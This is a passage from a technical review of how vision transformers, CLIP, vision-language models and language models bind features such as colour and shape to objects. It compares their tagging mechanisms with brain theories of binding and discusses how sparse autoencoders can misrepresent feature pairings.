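| Class token | deep network | 20.6 | 48.5% | 42.4% |
| All patches | attention, then quadratic | 3.1 | 92.2% | 94.1% |

A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, recovered almost nothing about the pairings. A quadratic probe, which also uses products of pairs of entries, did nearly as well as a deep network with about 46 times as many parameters, so most of the binding information that the probes could find in the class token was in quadratic form.

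A more restricted quadratic probe suggests what that form is. For each object, it projects the vector once for colour and once for shape, then takes the dot product of the two projections. It uses the same colour projection for all red objects and the same shape projection for all squares. This probe left only 2.4 bits more uncertainty than one with separate weights for every object.

The probe for the patch vectors learned to use a query to weight each patch, and the highest weight almost always fell on the object in question. Much of the binding thus came from the shared location of colour and shape. The original pixels also contain all the information about the objects, so the high score shows that the patch vectors keep this information accessible, but not that the model has grouped the patches into objects.

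Crowding and occlusion reduce binding information. In a dataset of simple three-dimensional shapes, Huang and colleagues lowered the camera so that objects hid more of each other. The share of binding information beyond features fell from 58.7% to 45.0%. They measured this using the class token together with the average of the patch vectors.

### Which patches belong together

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested directly for grouping. They trained probes to decide whether two patches of a photograph belonged to the same object. For patch vectors x and y, the most accurate probe computes:

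P(same object) = σ(xᵀW₁ᵀW₂y + b)

Here W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices, b is a learned offset, and σ turns the score into a probability. The probe transforms the two vectors and takes their dot product, as an attention step does.

Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so a probe that always outputs "different" is right 72.6% of the time. The quadratic probe was right 90.2% of the time on DINOv2-Large. It outperformed a linear probe and probes that first assigned each patch to a class or an individual object and then compared the results.

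The type of training made a large difference. DINOv2 learns to give similar representations to different views of the same image. The best results were 84.2% for a model trained to classify images, 82.9% for CLIP, and 76.3% for a masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in missing patches. All are vision transformers, so this architecture alone does not produce strong grouping.

DINOv2-Large grouped patches by object most clearly in its middle layers. Li and colleagues made an image with two identical red cars, a similar red car and a red boat. Early layers grouped patches with similar surfaces, such as red ones. Middle layers increasingly separated the individual objects, while later layers treated all the red cars as one group. A model's last layers may therefore be a poor place to look for the binding of similar objects.

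The researchers then tested whether the grouping signal matters. They shuffled the part of each patch vector that the probe used among the patches. New classifiers that used the altered vectors to outline individual objects scored 28.2%, down from 35.1% with the original vectors. Replacing each patch's signal with the average for its object, instead of shuffling, raised the score to 37.0%. These results suggest that the signal is useful, but the test assumes that the probe cleanly separates binding from other features. If it doesn't, shuffling also moves information about those features to the wrong patches.

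Patches of one object are often close together and similar in colour, so a probe might group them by those cues alone. Tartaglini and Lepori (2026), in *I Walk the Line*, tested whether models also use the continuity of an object's outline. Their images contained two identical blobs, so colour and texture could not separate the objects. In control images, they either rotated each patch in place or rearranged the patches within each object. Both changes break the outline but keep the contents of the patches.

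Probes trained on whole blobs were usually more accurate on whole blobs than on scrambled ones, so continuity helps. Accuracy on the scrambled images was still far above the 50.1% expected from guessing, so nearness and other cues must account for much of the probes' accuracy.

To find the attention heads responsible, the researchers rotated one patch on a blob's edge so that it either completed the curve or broke it. Some heads, mostly in the first four layers, gave the patch much more attention when it completed the curve. Many of the same heads responded to open curves and to objects in photographs. Removing the five most sensitive heads usually reduced the probes' accuracy more on whole blobs than on scrambled ones. These heads thus contribute to the grouping that the probes detect, at least in simple images where other cues are weak.

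### Why CLIP can't match pairs it has recorded

CLIP is poor at matching a picture of a red square and a blue circle to the right caption, yet probes can recover the objects from either its image vector or its caption vector alone. Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) offer an explanation in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*

They first found that CLIP's vector for a scene of two objects is roughly the sum of a vector for each object. In one image dataset, such sums accounted for up to 84% of the variation in the scene vectors, compared with 71% for sums of vectors for separate colours, shapes and other features. They could also edit a scene's vector by subtracting one object's vector and adding another's. In a dataset of simple three-dimensional shapes, the edited vector nearly always matched the intended scene better than it matched any other scene.

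A sum of objects can record the pairings if an object's vector is more than the sum of its features. We can write this as:

object(red, square) = red + square + extra(red, square)

The colours and shapes still cancel when we compare the two scenes, but the extra parts may not. A probe can learn the extra part for each combination from examples.

A linear probe identified the objects from CLIP's image vectors 96% of the time, but it was also right 71% of the time with an untrained network of the same design. CLIP's training may therefore explain only part of the probe's accuracy, since even random processing can mix features in ways that leave traces of their combinations.

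Matching an image to a caption is harder than training a probe, because the image encoder and the text encoder must produce compatible extra parts. These parts are more likely to match for a new combination of features if both encoders follow the same simple rule. To test for such a rule, Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's vectors from a list of each object's features. They then tested the networks on scenes made only of feature combinations left out of training.

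Once the networks had trained on more than 30% of the combinations, their predicted vectors showed which features were present with over 80% accuracy. For CLIP's image encoder, the predictions identified the objects with at most 20% accuracy. Larger networks and other prediction methods did not solve the problem. The researchers conclude that CLIP's encoders treat each combination largely as a special case. This probably explains the mismatch between images and captions, although the researchers did not test this explanation by giving CLIP a simpler rule.

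They did show that a model with separate encoders can learn to bind. They trained pairs of small transformers from scratch to match scenes with descriptions of objects, again holding back some combinations for testing. The wrong answers included objects made by swapping features between the scene's two objects, so a model could not succeed by recognising features alone.

With 400 possible objects, the models became accurate on new combinations after training on about half of them. With 2,500 or more, about 30% was usually enough. With 125,000, accuracy rose from below chance to nearly perfect as the share used in training increased from 30% to 40%. Most of these experiments represented scenes as lists of symbols, but encoders trained on pixels gave similar results.

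The successful models followed a rule that multiplies features. In the simplest version, the extra part is:

extra(red, square) = red′ × square′

Here red′ and square′ are a second set of learned vectors, which are multiplied entry by entry. The result is a compressed form of the tensor product. A model can learn red′ from red circles and square′ from blue squares, then compute the extra part for a red square it has never seen. A version that multiplied the features of both objects fitted the models best. Across about 500 trained models, those that identified new objects more accurately also fitted this rule better.

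The same rule failed almost completely to predict new objects in CLIP and DINOv2. This does not necessarily conflict with the products of colour and shape that Huang and colleagues found in DINOv2's class token, because their probes were trained on all 64 objects, though in different scenes. Products can be a good way to read familiar combinations from a vector even if the model has no general rule for producing new ones.

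### Position tags in vision-language models

A typical vision-language model avoids the class token's bottleneck by passing the image encoder's patch vectors to a language model, which processes them alongside the words. Since patch vectors can hold nearly all the binding information, errors may arise when the language model fails to find the right patches.

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, studied this step in Qwen2-VL-7B. The model had to complete a caption that described all but one of several coloured shapes in an image. At the caption's last word, the model's vector first represented the missing object's position, most clearly in layers 19 and 20. The object's colour and shape became clear a few layers later. The model seems to locate the object and then use its position as a tag, which the researchers call a position ID, to retrieve the features there.

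They tested this by patching the outputs of attention heads from a run on a second image into a run on the first. In one experiment, the second image showed the same two objects with their positions swapped. Patching certain heads, mainly in layers 18 to 21, made the model more likely to name the colour of the object it had already described. Those heads had passed on the position, in the second image, of the object missing from the description. In the first image, the object already described was in that position. A second group of heads, mainly in layers 21 to 27, retrieved the features.

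They also exchanged the tags, much as Feng and Steinhardt had done with words. Each image had four objects in a square grid, and the model had to give the colour of a named shape. They measured the average difference between the patch keys at position B and those at position A. In each new image, they added this difference to the keys at A and subtracted it from those at B. When they did this in layers 21 to 28, the model gave the colour of the object at the other position in 93% to 99% of cases. The change was much less effective in earlier layers.

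These tags become less distinct when objects share features. Assouel and colleagues compared grids in which every object had its own colour and shape, or nearly so, with grids that used every combination of a few colours and shapes. To try to repair the tags in the second kind of grid, they replaced the last word's vector at layer 18 with an average from grids of the first kind in which the missing object was in the same place.

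| Grid | Few shared features | Many shared features | Many shared features, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 × 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The repair recovered about half of the lost accuracy, so poor position tags cause a large part of the errors. It is not a practical remedy, because choosing the right replacement required knowing where the missing object was.

### Where the position tags come from

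Cui and colleagues used five models from the Qwen, Gemma and Pixtral families to test whether the image encoder or the language model creates the tags. They trained probes to tell from an object's patches whether it was first, second or third in a row or column. When they applied the probes to the rest of the image, the output for background patches near each object matched the output for the object itself, in a strip perpendicular to the row. The image encoder had therefore spread information about the objects' order well beyond the objects.

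The model used the information in these strips. The researchers replaced the vectors for the left and right objects with vectors from another image, chosen so that the colours stayed the same and only the order information changed. Replacing only the objects' patches did not reliably change the answer, but replacing the strips as well made the model choose the object on the other side.

That result is hard to reconcile fully with the earlier experiment, in which changing only the keys of the objects' own patches was enough. Assouel and colleagues changed keys in the later layers and asked about an object identified by its shape, whereas Cui and colleagues replaced whole patch vectors and asked about an object identified by its position relative to another.

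The language model can also create order information itself, which partly compensates when the encoder's signal is missing. Cui and colleagues removed that signal by replacing each object's vectors with vectors from an image of that object alone in the centre, and the background's vectors with vectors from an empty image. Accuracy dropped sharply but stayed above the 33% expected from guessing. Swapping only the objects' patches in layers 11 to 20 now did change the answer.

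The researchers strengthened the encoder's signal by adding to every patch vector the directions that their probes had learned, without giving the model the objects' locations. This reduced the models' errors on ordinary photographs in a test of whether one object was to the left or right of another, or above or below it.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen2-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without a change | 53% | 60% |
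| Accuracy with random directions added | 57% | 65% |
| Accuracy with position directions added | 72% | 82% |
| Errors corrected by position directions | 40% | 54% |

The researchers adjusted the strength of the change for each image, which makes the results look better than one fixed setting would. They report that the gains persisted when they chose the strength using separate images. The task also tests the binding of objects to places rather than colours to shapes. Still, a direction learned from horizontal arrangements corrected almost as many vertical errors as one learned from vertical arrangements, so the signal seems fairly general.

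### Pointing to one object at a time

In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026) identified a likely reason why shared features cause errors. They gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B search displays in which some objects shared a feature with the target and others shared none. The model's attention went mainly to the objects that shared a feature. In a search for a green T, it would therefore also pick up information from green Ls and red Ts.

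People can avoid such interference by inspecting objects one at a time. Some vision-language models, such as Molmo, can do something similar by pointing, which means writing each object's coordinates before answering. Molmo's developers trained it to produce the coordinates but did not train its attention directly.

Haputhanthri and colleagues found that Molmo's attention nevertheless moved from object to object as it wrote. The centre of attention matched the written coordinates most closely in layer 19. When they replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another, the model became more likely to write the second object's coordinates. A small set of heads in layer 19 produced most of this effect. The model also kept track of its progress. When the researchers moved its attention ahead to a later object, the model continued from there, but when they moved its attention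 back to an earlier one, the model did not recount the objects in between.

To test whether pointing improves accuracy, the researchers fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-VL, one that gave only the final answer and one that first wrote each object's coordinates, shape and colour. For the search task, both versions were trained on 2,000 displays of 50 coloured letters with at most one target. Both were almost always right when there was one target, but only the pointing version remained accurate when there were more, even though extra targets should make the task easier.

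Both versions were trained to count objects in displays of up to ten. With 11 to 15 objects, the pointing version still did well, but the other version's accuracy fell to zero. Pointing also improved counting in photographs, though both versions did poorly there even with numbers of objects within the training range.

The accuracy figures alone don't establish the researchers' conclusion that pointing eliminates binding errors. When most or all of the letters are targets, there are few or no wrong pairings to make, so the direct version must have failed for another reason. The researchers suggest that it had learned statistical shortcuts. The pointing version's training also included the shape and colour of every object it pointed to, which is much more information than a single correct answer.

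The change in attention is better evidence about binding. After learning to point, the model gave much less attention to the distractors and more to the target, which should reduce the mixing of features from different objects. One drawback of the method is that the model has to write a description of each object it inspects. It also requires training examples with the coordinates of every object, and Haputhanthri and colleagues doubt that developers could produce these for a wide range of tasks.

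## Which brain mechanisms have a counterpart in attention

Transformers attach tags to words and image patches, and several accounts of the brain also rely on some kind of label. A loose likeness is easy to find, because any system that solves the binding problem must somehow mark which features belong together. Six questions make the comparison stricter:

1. Is the label independent of content? A label for the square's features should work the same way whether the square is red or blue.
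2. Do all the features of one object share it?
3. Does the system read it by matching, so that the label on "square" leads to the colour with the same label?
4. Is it causally necessary? Changing or removing it should change which features the system pairs.
5. Can it keep several objects apart at the same time?
6. Does it fail in the same way as its supposed counterpart?

The answers to these questions could be the same for a pattern of spikes and a list of numbers, because none of the questions is about what a mechanism is made of. The table applies the questions to four brain proposals and to the binding IDs of language models. The brain entries describe what each proposal claims, except in the row on causal evidence.

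| | Shared phase | Raised firing rate | Attended location | Conjunction cell | Binding ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of content | yes | yes, but a strong stimulus also raises the rate | yes | no | mostly |
| Shared by an object's features | yes | yes | yes | one cell for the whole combination | yes |
| Read by matching | yes, by coincidence | no, by strength | yes, by place | no | yes, most clearly in one Gemma model |
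| Causal evidence | none for binding | late V1 activity is necessary, but the raised rate itself may not be | binding errors after parietal damage | not established | exchanging tags exchanges the answers |
| Objects at once | a few | one | one | many, if each has a cell | several, less reliably in long lists |
| Typical error | pairing features of objects with neighbouring phases | spread to the wrong object | mispairing when attention is busy | no response to a new combination | confusing neighbouring pairs |

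Binding IDs are not necessary in every task. Models sometimes use direct binding instead, and in long lists they rely partly on words and pointers.

### A shared phase and a shared tag

Among the brain mechanisms proposed for binding, synchrony uses the label most like a binding ID. The phase that links "Mary" to "owner" in Shastri and Ajjanagadde's network carries no information about Mary, just as the tags that link "Bob" to "Thailand" in Feng and Steinhardt's texts carry none about Bob. Both kinds of label can be reused, and both become unreliable when two labels are too close together.

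A phase differs from a tag mainly in that it depends on when neurons fire. It lasts only while they keep firing, and one cycle has room for only a few phases. A tag is stored in a token's vector, so it remains available as long as the model keeps that vector or the keys and values computed from it.

Binding is also easier for a transformer. If two objects are red, the same "red" neurons in the brain may have to fire in two phases. A transformer has a separate vector for each mention of "red", so each vector needs only one tag.

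A binding ID therefore does the job that theorists proposed for synchrony, but without relying on timing. The evidence that binding IDs do this job is much stronger than the evidence that synchrony does it in the brain, because researchers have swapped the IDs and seen the model's answers change.

How models read the tags is less certain. When Oh and Demberg changed the tag only in the keys for the boxes, Gemma 2 9B switched its attention to the other pair in 42% of cases, but the scores of the possible answers hardly changed. Changing the tag only in the keys for the objects switched attention in 35% of cases and changed the scores substantially. The match with the object therefore seems to matter most for the answer. In Gemma 3 12B, changing the query switched attention in only 4% of cases, compared with 8% for random changes. Oh and Demberg note that their method assumes the tags are roughly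 linear, so it may underestimate the mechanism where they aren't.

### Angles in rotary position encoding

Many language models, including Llama 3 and Gemma 3, do use something that looks like a phase. Rotary position encoding divides each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow on a plane. It then rotates the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, write the resulting attention score, before scaling, as a sum over these pairs:

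Score = Σ μ_q μ_k cos((s − t)θ + φ_k − φ_q)

Here t is the position of the query, s is the position of the key, and θ is the angle by which the pair rotates per token. The μs are the lengths of the two arrows, and the φs are their angles before rotation. The score is highest when the rotated arrows point the same way. *Do traveling waves make good positional encodings?* (2025) compares rotary encoding to codes that represent information as phases, and suggests that attention pushes the phases of related tokens toward alignment.

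This resemblance is not enough for binding by phase, because the rotation depends on a word's position and not on the object it describes. Suppose each word adds 30 degrees of rotation. In "the square beside the circle is red", "square" is the second word, "circle" the fifth and "red" the seventh, so they are rotated by 60, 150 and 210 degrees. If phase marked the object, "red" would have the same angle as "square", but it is 150 degrees from "square" and only 60 degrees from "circle".

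The cosine is not evidence of a phase code either. The dot product of any two vectors in a plane equals their lengths multiplied by the cosine of the angle between them, so attention without rotary encoding also depends on the angles between vectors. When Feng and Steinhardt changed the rotations to swap the apparent positions of two names, the model's pairings stayed the same.

Training could in principle put an object's tag into the angles φ, since the model computes them from the token vectors. But the score would then combine the tag with the distance between the words. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues argue that this mixing of content and position is a weakness of rotary encoding. They trained small transformers to find, for example, the character three places to the left of "z" in a string. The models were right 11% of the time with rotary encoding and 95% of the time with an alternative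 in which content sets only the lengths and position sets the angles, apart from a fixed learned offset.

That alternative separates two signals, much as the synchrony hypothesis separates firing rate from phase. But its angles still represent position, so it does not bind by phase either. Its advantage in ordinary language was small. In a model with 774 million parameters, it reduced perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 15.85 to 15.45.

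Even with rotary encoding, trained models seem to keep matching by position partly separate from matching by meaning. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) found that heads in Gemma 7B use the fast-rotating pairs of dimensions to attend to particular positions and the slow-rotating pairs to match meaning. Matches between tags would probably also work best in the slow pairs, where the rotation matters least.

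### Networks with built-in oscillators

Some researchers have deliberately built synchronisation into networks. Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, started from Yoshiki Kuramoto's model of connected oscillators, in which the angle θᵢ of oscillator i changes at the rate:

ωᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

Here ωᵢ is oscillator i's own speed, and Jᵢⱼ is the strength of oscillator j's influence on it. A positive Jᵢⱼ pulls their angles together and a negative one pushes them apart, so groups of oscillators can synchronize. Miyato and colleagues replaced each angle with a direction in several dimensions. Their version that was best at finding objects uses attention to compute the connections.

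They trained these networks to produce similar outputs for different crops and recolourings of the same image, without showing them where the objects were. They then clustered the output vectors and compared the clusters with the true objects. In the table, a score of 100 means a perfect grouping and 0 means a grouping no better than random. The comparison network repeats ordinary attention layers.

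| Images | Ordinary attention | With oscillators |
|---|---|---|
| Tetrominoes (block shapes) | 85.8 | 88.6 |
| dSprites (flat shapes) | 68.1 | 78.3 |
| CLEVR (solid shapes) | 82.5 | 91.0 |
| CLEVRTex (textured shapes and backgrounds) | 76.3 | 80.5 |

On photographs from the Pascal VOC dataset, the network's clusters had an average overlap of 50.3% with individual objects, compared with 47.3% for the best of three ordinary transformers.

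These results show that synchronising dynamics can help a network group features, but not that each object has its own phase. Miyato and colleagues clustered the network's output vectors, not the directions of the oscillators. The network computes those outputs from the lengths of combined oscillators, so rotating all the oscillators together would not change the outputs. The version closest to a phase in the brain, in which each oscillator had a single angle, scored only 44.6 on CLEVRTex and did not learn its training task well.

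Rotary encoding did not particularly help these oscillators. A one-layer network scored 65.7 on CLEVRTex with rotary encoding and 72.0 with a position encoding added to the vectors instead.

Miyato and colleagues also acknowledge that their oscillators have a fixed length, so they cannot indicate whether a feature is present. The synchrony hypothesis requires one signal for whether a feature is present and another for which object it belongs to. Fanaskov and Oseledets (2025), in *Binding threshold units with artificial oscillatory neurons*, propose a theory that separates these signals. In it, ordinary units represent how strongly neurons fire, and oscillators help those units exchange information.

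*CORE*, a network by Touska and Cerfontaine (2026), comes closer to the original hypothesis. The length of each feature's vector indicates whether the feature is present, and its direction indicates which object it belongs to. When the network combines vectors, features of different objects can cancel each other. For example, the average of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) is zero, although both features are strongly active. To prevent this, the network averages the length of the combined vector (here 0) with the average length of the originals (here 1), which gives a length of 0.5.

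An earlier network of this kind, Rotating Features, changed the direction of its vectors by adding a learned vector, which also changed their lengths. CORE rotates the vectors instead. On images of four shapes in up to five colours, CORE scored 0.991 out of 1 for grouping, compared with 0.494 for Rotating Features, which tended to group different shapes that had the same colour.

The rotation accounts for only part of CORE's advantage. Touska and Cerfontaine also changed how the network produces its output image. On block shapes, those changes alone raised the score of Rotating Features from 0.127 to 0.923, and the full CORE network reached 0.977. On Pascal VOC, CORE's overlap with individual objects was 40.8%, well below that of Miyato and colleagues' network.

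### Synchronisation in language models

Nunley (2026), in *Kuramoto Attention*, applied the same idea to language. Each token is a set of angles instead of an ordinary vector. Queries and keys select earlier tokens as usual, but the layer then moves each of the token's angles towards those of the selected tokens. Before further scaling, the change in an angle θₜ is:

Σᵤ Aₜᵤ sin(θᵤ − θₜ)

Here Aₜᵤ is the attention weight from token t to token u. The expression is exactly the coupling term in Kuramoto's model, with attention weights as the connection strengths. Rotary encoding affects which tokens the layer selects, but the layer then synchronises angles that do not include the rotation. So even here, the angle for position is separate from the state that tokens share.

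The table gives average test results in bits per character for Wikipedia text and bits per byte for code, where lower is better.

| Text and model size | Kuramoto Attention | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 1 million parameters | 1.629 | 1.610 |
| Wikipedia, 5 million parameters | 1.468 | 1.461 |
| Code, 1 million parameters | 1.235 | 1.223 |
| Code, 5 million parameters | 1.127 | 1.137 |

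One of the six larger models trained on Wikipedia did much worse than the others. Among the six, Kuramoto Attention had a slightly better median, at 1.452 against 1.455. The models are tiny by current standards, but they show that a network can predict text with a synchronising form of attention.

In a trained model, the tokens that each token attended to had closely matching angles, while angles across the whole text became more varied in later layers. The synchrony hypothesis likewise requires agreement within groups and differences between them. But each group here is the set of tokens that one token attends to, and Nunley did not test whether a colour and its shape share an angle that the model uses to pair them.

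Nunley's *Attention as Frustrated Synchronization* (2026) identifies a limit of pure agreement. Aligning a token with an earlier one records where that context is, but prediction requires knowing what came after it. The follow-up network therefore also pulls each token towards the tokens that follow the ones it attends to. With about one million parameters, it reached 1.605 bits per character on Wikipedia text, compared with 1.626 for a transformer trained for just as long. The gain was greatest on passages that repeated earlier text, where Kuramoto Attention had been weakest.

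Researchers deliberately built oscillators into all these networks. Alamia, Muzellec and colleagues (2025) also designed their network, *GASPnet*, to combine agreement between queries and keys with binding by synchrony. These designs show that synchrony can be useful in an artificial network, but they are not evidence that it occurs in an ordinary transformer. Binding IDs, by contrast, appeared in models that no one had designed to use them.

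Ordinary attention has a related tendency to draw token vectors into clusters. Miyato and colleagues cite a mathematical proof that repeated self-attention with normalisation does this. Clustering can help with binding only if it stops at the boundaries between objects, because tokens that become alike lose the differences that keep objects apart.

### Two things called attention

The shared word "attention" makes transformers seem more like brains than they are. In Treisman's and Roelfsema's accounts, attention has a limited capacity. A viewer selects one location or object at the expense of others, and a competing task can use up that capacity.

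A transformer computes separate attention weights for each token, in every head and every layer, so "square" can draw information from "red" in the same step as "circle" draws it from "blue". The model has no single focus of attention that something like the digit task in Treisman and Schmidt's experiment could divert.

According to *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans* (2023), attention in transformers got its name because it mixes information selectively. The same paper cites evidence from Mehrani and Tsotsos that the weights in vision transformers perform some perceptual grouping. *Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (2026) also cites their work, titled *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention*.

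### Raised firing rates and attention weights

Attention weights are the nearest counterpart to raised firing rates because both select by strength. A neuron that fires faster has more influence on later areas, and a token with a larger weight contributes more to the sum that attention computes. Retrieval depends on this selection. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, blocking attention in layers 11 to 16 from the last token to the entity named in the question reduced accuracy from 98% to 37%.

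But an attention weight belongs to one pair of tokens in one head, so it is not a label that an object's features share. Another token may give the same word a completely different weight. The weight also isn't passed on: if "square" gives "red" a weight of 0.98, the next layer receives the mixture that the weight produced, not the weight itself. Any lasting record has to be in that mixture, either as a copied colour or as a tag.

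A raised firing rate marks an object only while the viewer attends to it. A transformer, by contrast, keeps the result of each selection by adding it to a token's vector, where later layers can use it. Attention weights therefore correspond to the raised rate's role in selecting an object, but not to its role in labeling it.

The spread of raised activity through an object may have a better counterpart in image models. In a self-supervised vision transformer, a patch's closest matches are likely to be on the same object, and the 2023 paper on affinity used such matches to predict how grouping unfolds over time in people. Patches along a curve could be joined in a similar way if each passed activity to its closest matches.

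### Location as an index

Of feature integration theory's two claims, only the claim that location serves as an index has a close counterpart in transformer attention. Treisman proposed that the brain retrieves features by their place on a master map, and the vision-language models that Assouel and colleagues studied retrieve them by position ID.

In text, order of mention can take the place of location. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) proposes that a question moves the last token's vector to the address of a fact, and that the text supplies the content at that address. If a text states that Alice eats the apple and Bob eats the pear, a question about Bob moves the vector to the address of the second fact, whatever that fact contains.

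A transformer can tag every object-attribute pair in a text before it reaches the question, so the claim that a viewer must inspect objects one at a time does not apply to it. Training can teach a model to inspect objects in sequence, as Molmo does when it points to them, but the architecture does not require it.

People and language models both mix up the attributes of neighbouring objects, but perhaps for different reasons. Visual crowding may explain many of the errors in people, while the likely cause in language models is overlap between the tags that link attributes to objects. The similarity is therefore weak evidence for a shared mechanism.

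### Conjunction cells and feedforward units

The units in a transformer's feedforward step can act as conjunction cells, but as in the brain, there are too few of them to give every combination of attributes its own unit. GPT-2 Small has 36,864 such units (3,072 in each of its 12 layers), while five attributes with ten possible values each form 100,000 combinations.

A conjunction cell is also part of a network's fixed connections. A unit that represents red squares may be useful, but no model already has a unit for the fact that Bob lives in Thailand.

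However, feedforward networks do not have to rely on conjunction cells. Li and Webb trained one that could retrieve newly paired words without attention because it received all the words at once, whereas a transformer's feedforward step receives one token's vector at a time.

### Features that were never apart

Scholte and de Haan hold that the visual cortex codes features together. Transformers that process images as patches do something similar, since one vector represents both the colour and the outline at a given place from the first layer.

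But this does not explain how a model groups patches into objects, nor does it apply to text, where "red" and "square" begin as separate vectors. A transformer therefore provides evidence for both sides of the dispute. Coding features together makes binding easier within a patch, but another mechanism is still needed to bind features that begin apart.

### What computes the tag?

Shadlen and Movshon objected that synchrony could mark a group of features but didn't explain how the brain works out which features belong to it. The same objection applies to binding IDs. Matching tags on "Bob" and "Thailand" explain how a model finds the answer later, but not how it identified the two words as a pair.

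Tartaglini and Lepori found attention heads that compute one of the cues for grouping in images by following an object's outline from patch to patch. Nearness and similar colour also contribute, but no one has traced how a model combines all of these cues into one tag.

Li and Webb traced how a label is computed from the input in a simpler case. In their pattern task, heads in the first layer compared the third word of the example with the two before it and attended to the identical one. The heads' output was much the same for every example that followed the same rule, whatever its words. Attention can therefore produce a content-independent label by comparing content, though this label represented a word's role in a pattern rather than membership of an object.

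In the usual tests of language models, the first person goes with the first country, which makes the task easy. Order alone would not be enough for "Alice, unlike Bob, lives in France", where Bob's name is closer to the country. The model has to use grammar to assign the right tags, and researchers have not yet shown how it does so.

Shadlen and Movshon also asked why higher areas of the brain would send a grouping back to V1 when they had already computed it. This question doesn't arise for a transformer, because each layer adds its results to the token vectors that the next layer reads. The model passes a grouping on by writing a tag into a vector.

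## What is lost when features are read as independent directions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how small networks can store more features than they have dimensions. Their account of features as directions still guides much interpretability research. In a footnote, they describe a scene with a red triangle and a blue square and state that their work "does not engage with the binding question". They treat the scene as four features that happen to occur together.

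In Elhage and colleagues' account, linearity means that each feature has its own direction, and decomposability means that a vector breaks down into features whose meanings don't depend on one another. They consider decomposability more important because it lets researchers study a large network one feature at a time. But a list of separate features leaves out which ones are paired, because a pairing is a fact about two features together.

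In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) note, for example, that the sum of a "duck" vector and a "capybara" vector doesn't show which animal is sitting on the other. If networks do record such relations, methods that look only for a list of features could find several directions for a single concept or miss some information. They call their arguments conjectural, and experiments have since tested some of them.

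### A sparse autoencoder and the two scenes

Suppose a sparse autoencoder receives the plain sum of the features in a scene, and its dictionary has one entry each for red, blue, square and circle. All four entries are then active both for a red square with a blue circle and for a blue square with a red circle. The list of active entries is still an accurate description of the vector, because summing the features had already discarded which color belonged to which shape.

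A larger dictionary can be misleading because it may combine attributes that the network represents separately. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. Six entries can describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. With nine entries, one for each combination, only one needs to be active. Because training discourages using many entries at once, it favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square" if the dictionary has room.

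Many sparse autoencoders penalise the total strength of the active entries. If the directions for red and square have length 1 and are at right angles, a red square is the vector (1, 1). Separate entries for red and square need a strength of 1 each, or 2 in total. A single entry of length 1 that points along the diagonal reconstructs the vector equally well with a strength of √2, about 1.41.

For the summed scenes, the choice looks like this:

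| Active entries | Number active | Total strength | Scenes with this sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| red, blue, square, circle | 4 | 4 | both |
| red square, blue circle | 2 | 2.83 | both |
| red circle, blue square | 2 | 2.83 | both |

The penalty favours combined entries but does not favour correct combinations over incorrect ones. The autoencoder receives the same vector for both scenes, so it must produce the same output for both. If that output is "red square, blue circle", it is a binding error for the second scene, and a researcher could mistake it for a fact about what the model represents.

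Combined entries are safer when a vector describes only one object. They can also work for two objects if the vector contains something beyond the sum of the features, such as the extra part that Uselis and colleagues found in CLIP's vectors for whole objects.

### Do autoencoders learn combined entries?

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) tested sparse autoencoders on two sets of two features, comparable to two colours and two shapes. Each input contained one feature from each set. A small network compressed the inputs into two dimensions, and autoencoders trained on the result mostly learned the pairs instead of the original features. Even when 75% of the inputs contained only a single feature, the autoencoders did not reliably find the originals.

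Readers of the post objected, and Anders agreed, that the first dataset contained nothing to identify the original features. The two features in each input always had the same strength, so every input lay on a diagonal, and the diagonals were the natural directions to learn. In the second dataset the strengths varied independently, but the diagonals were still the main directions of variation. The post also predicts that autoencoders will recover the original features when each set is large, because any one pair is then rare. The experiment shows that sparsity can produce combined entries, but it doesn't measure how common they are in language models.

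Leask and colleagues looked for more basic directions within the features of GPT-2 Small. They took a sparse autoencoder with 49,152 entries and trained a second one, which they call a meta-SAE, to rewrite each entry's direction as a sum of a few more basic directions. The meta-SAE had 2,304 entries and used about four for each direction. The entry for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of an entry's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct entry from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

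These parts resembled the entries of smaller autoencoders trained directly on the model, so larger dictionaries seem to combine features that smaller ones keep separate. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The remaining 45% may be error or may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists.

A smaller dictionary is not a simple remedy. When Leask and colleagues moved entries from larger autoencoders into smaller ones, some of these entries added information the smaller ones had missed. They conclude that no single size gives a complete list of basic features, and recommend choosing the size to suit the task.

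Two changes to training help to some extent, though neither can recover a pairing that the vector no longer contains. A Matryoshka sparse autoencoder nests its dictionaries inside one another and requires the smallest to reconstruct the vector by itself, which keeps the smallest dictionary's entries general. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, report that this design reduces the number of combined entries but does not eliminate them. *MetaSAEs* (2026) instead penalises entries that break down into others. The resulting entries were active together less often and scored better for interpretability, and a stronger penalty had a larger effect.

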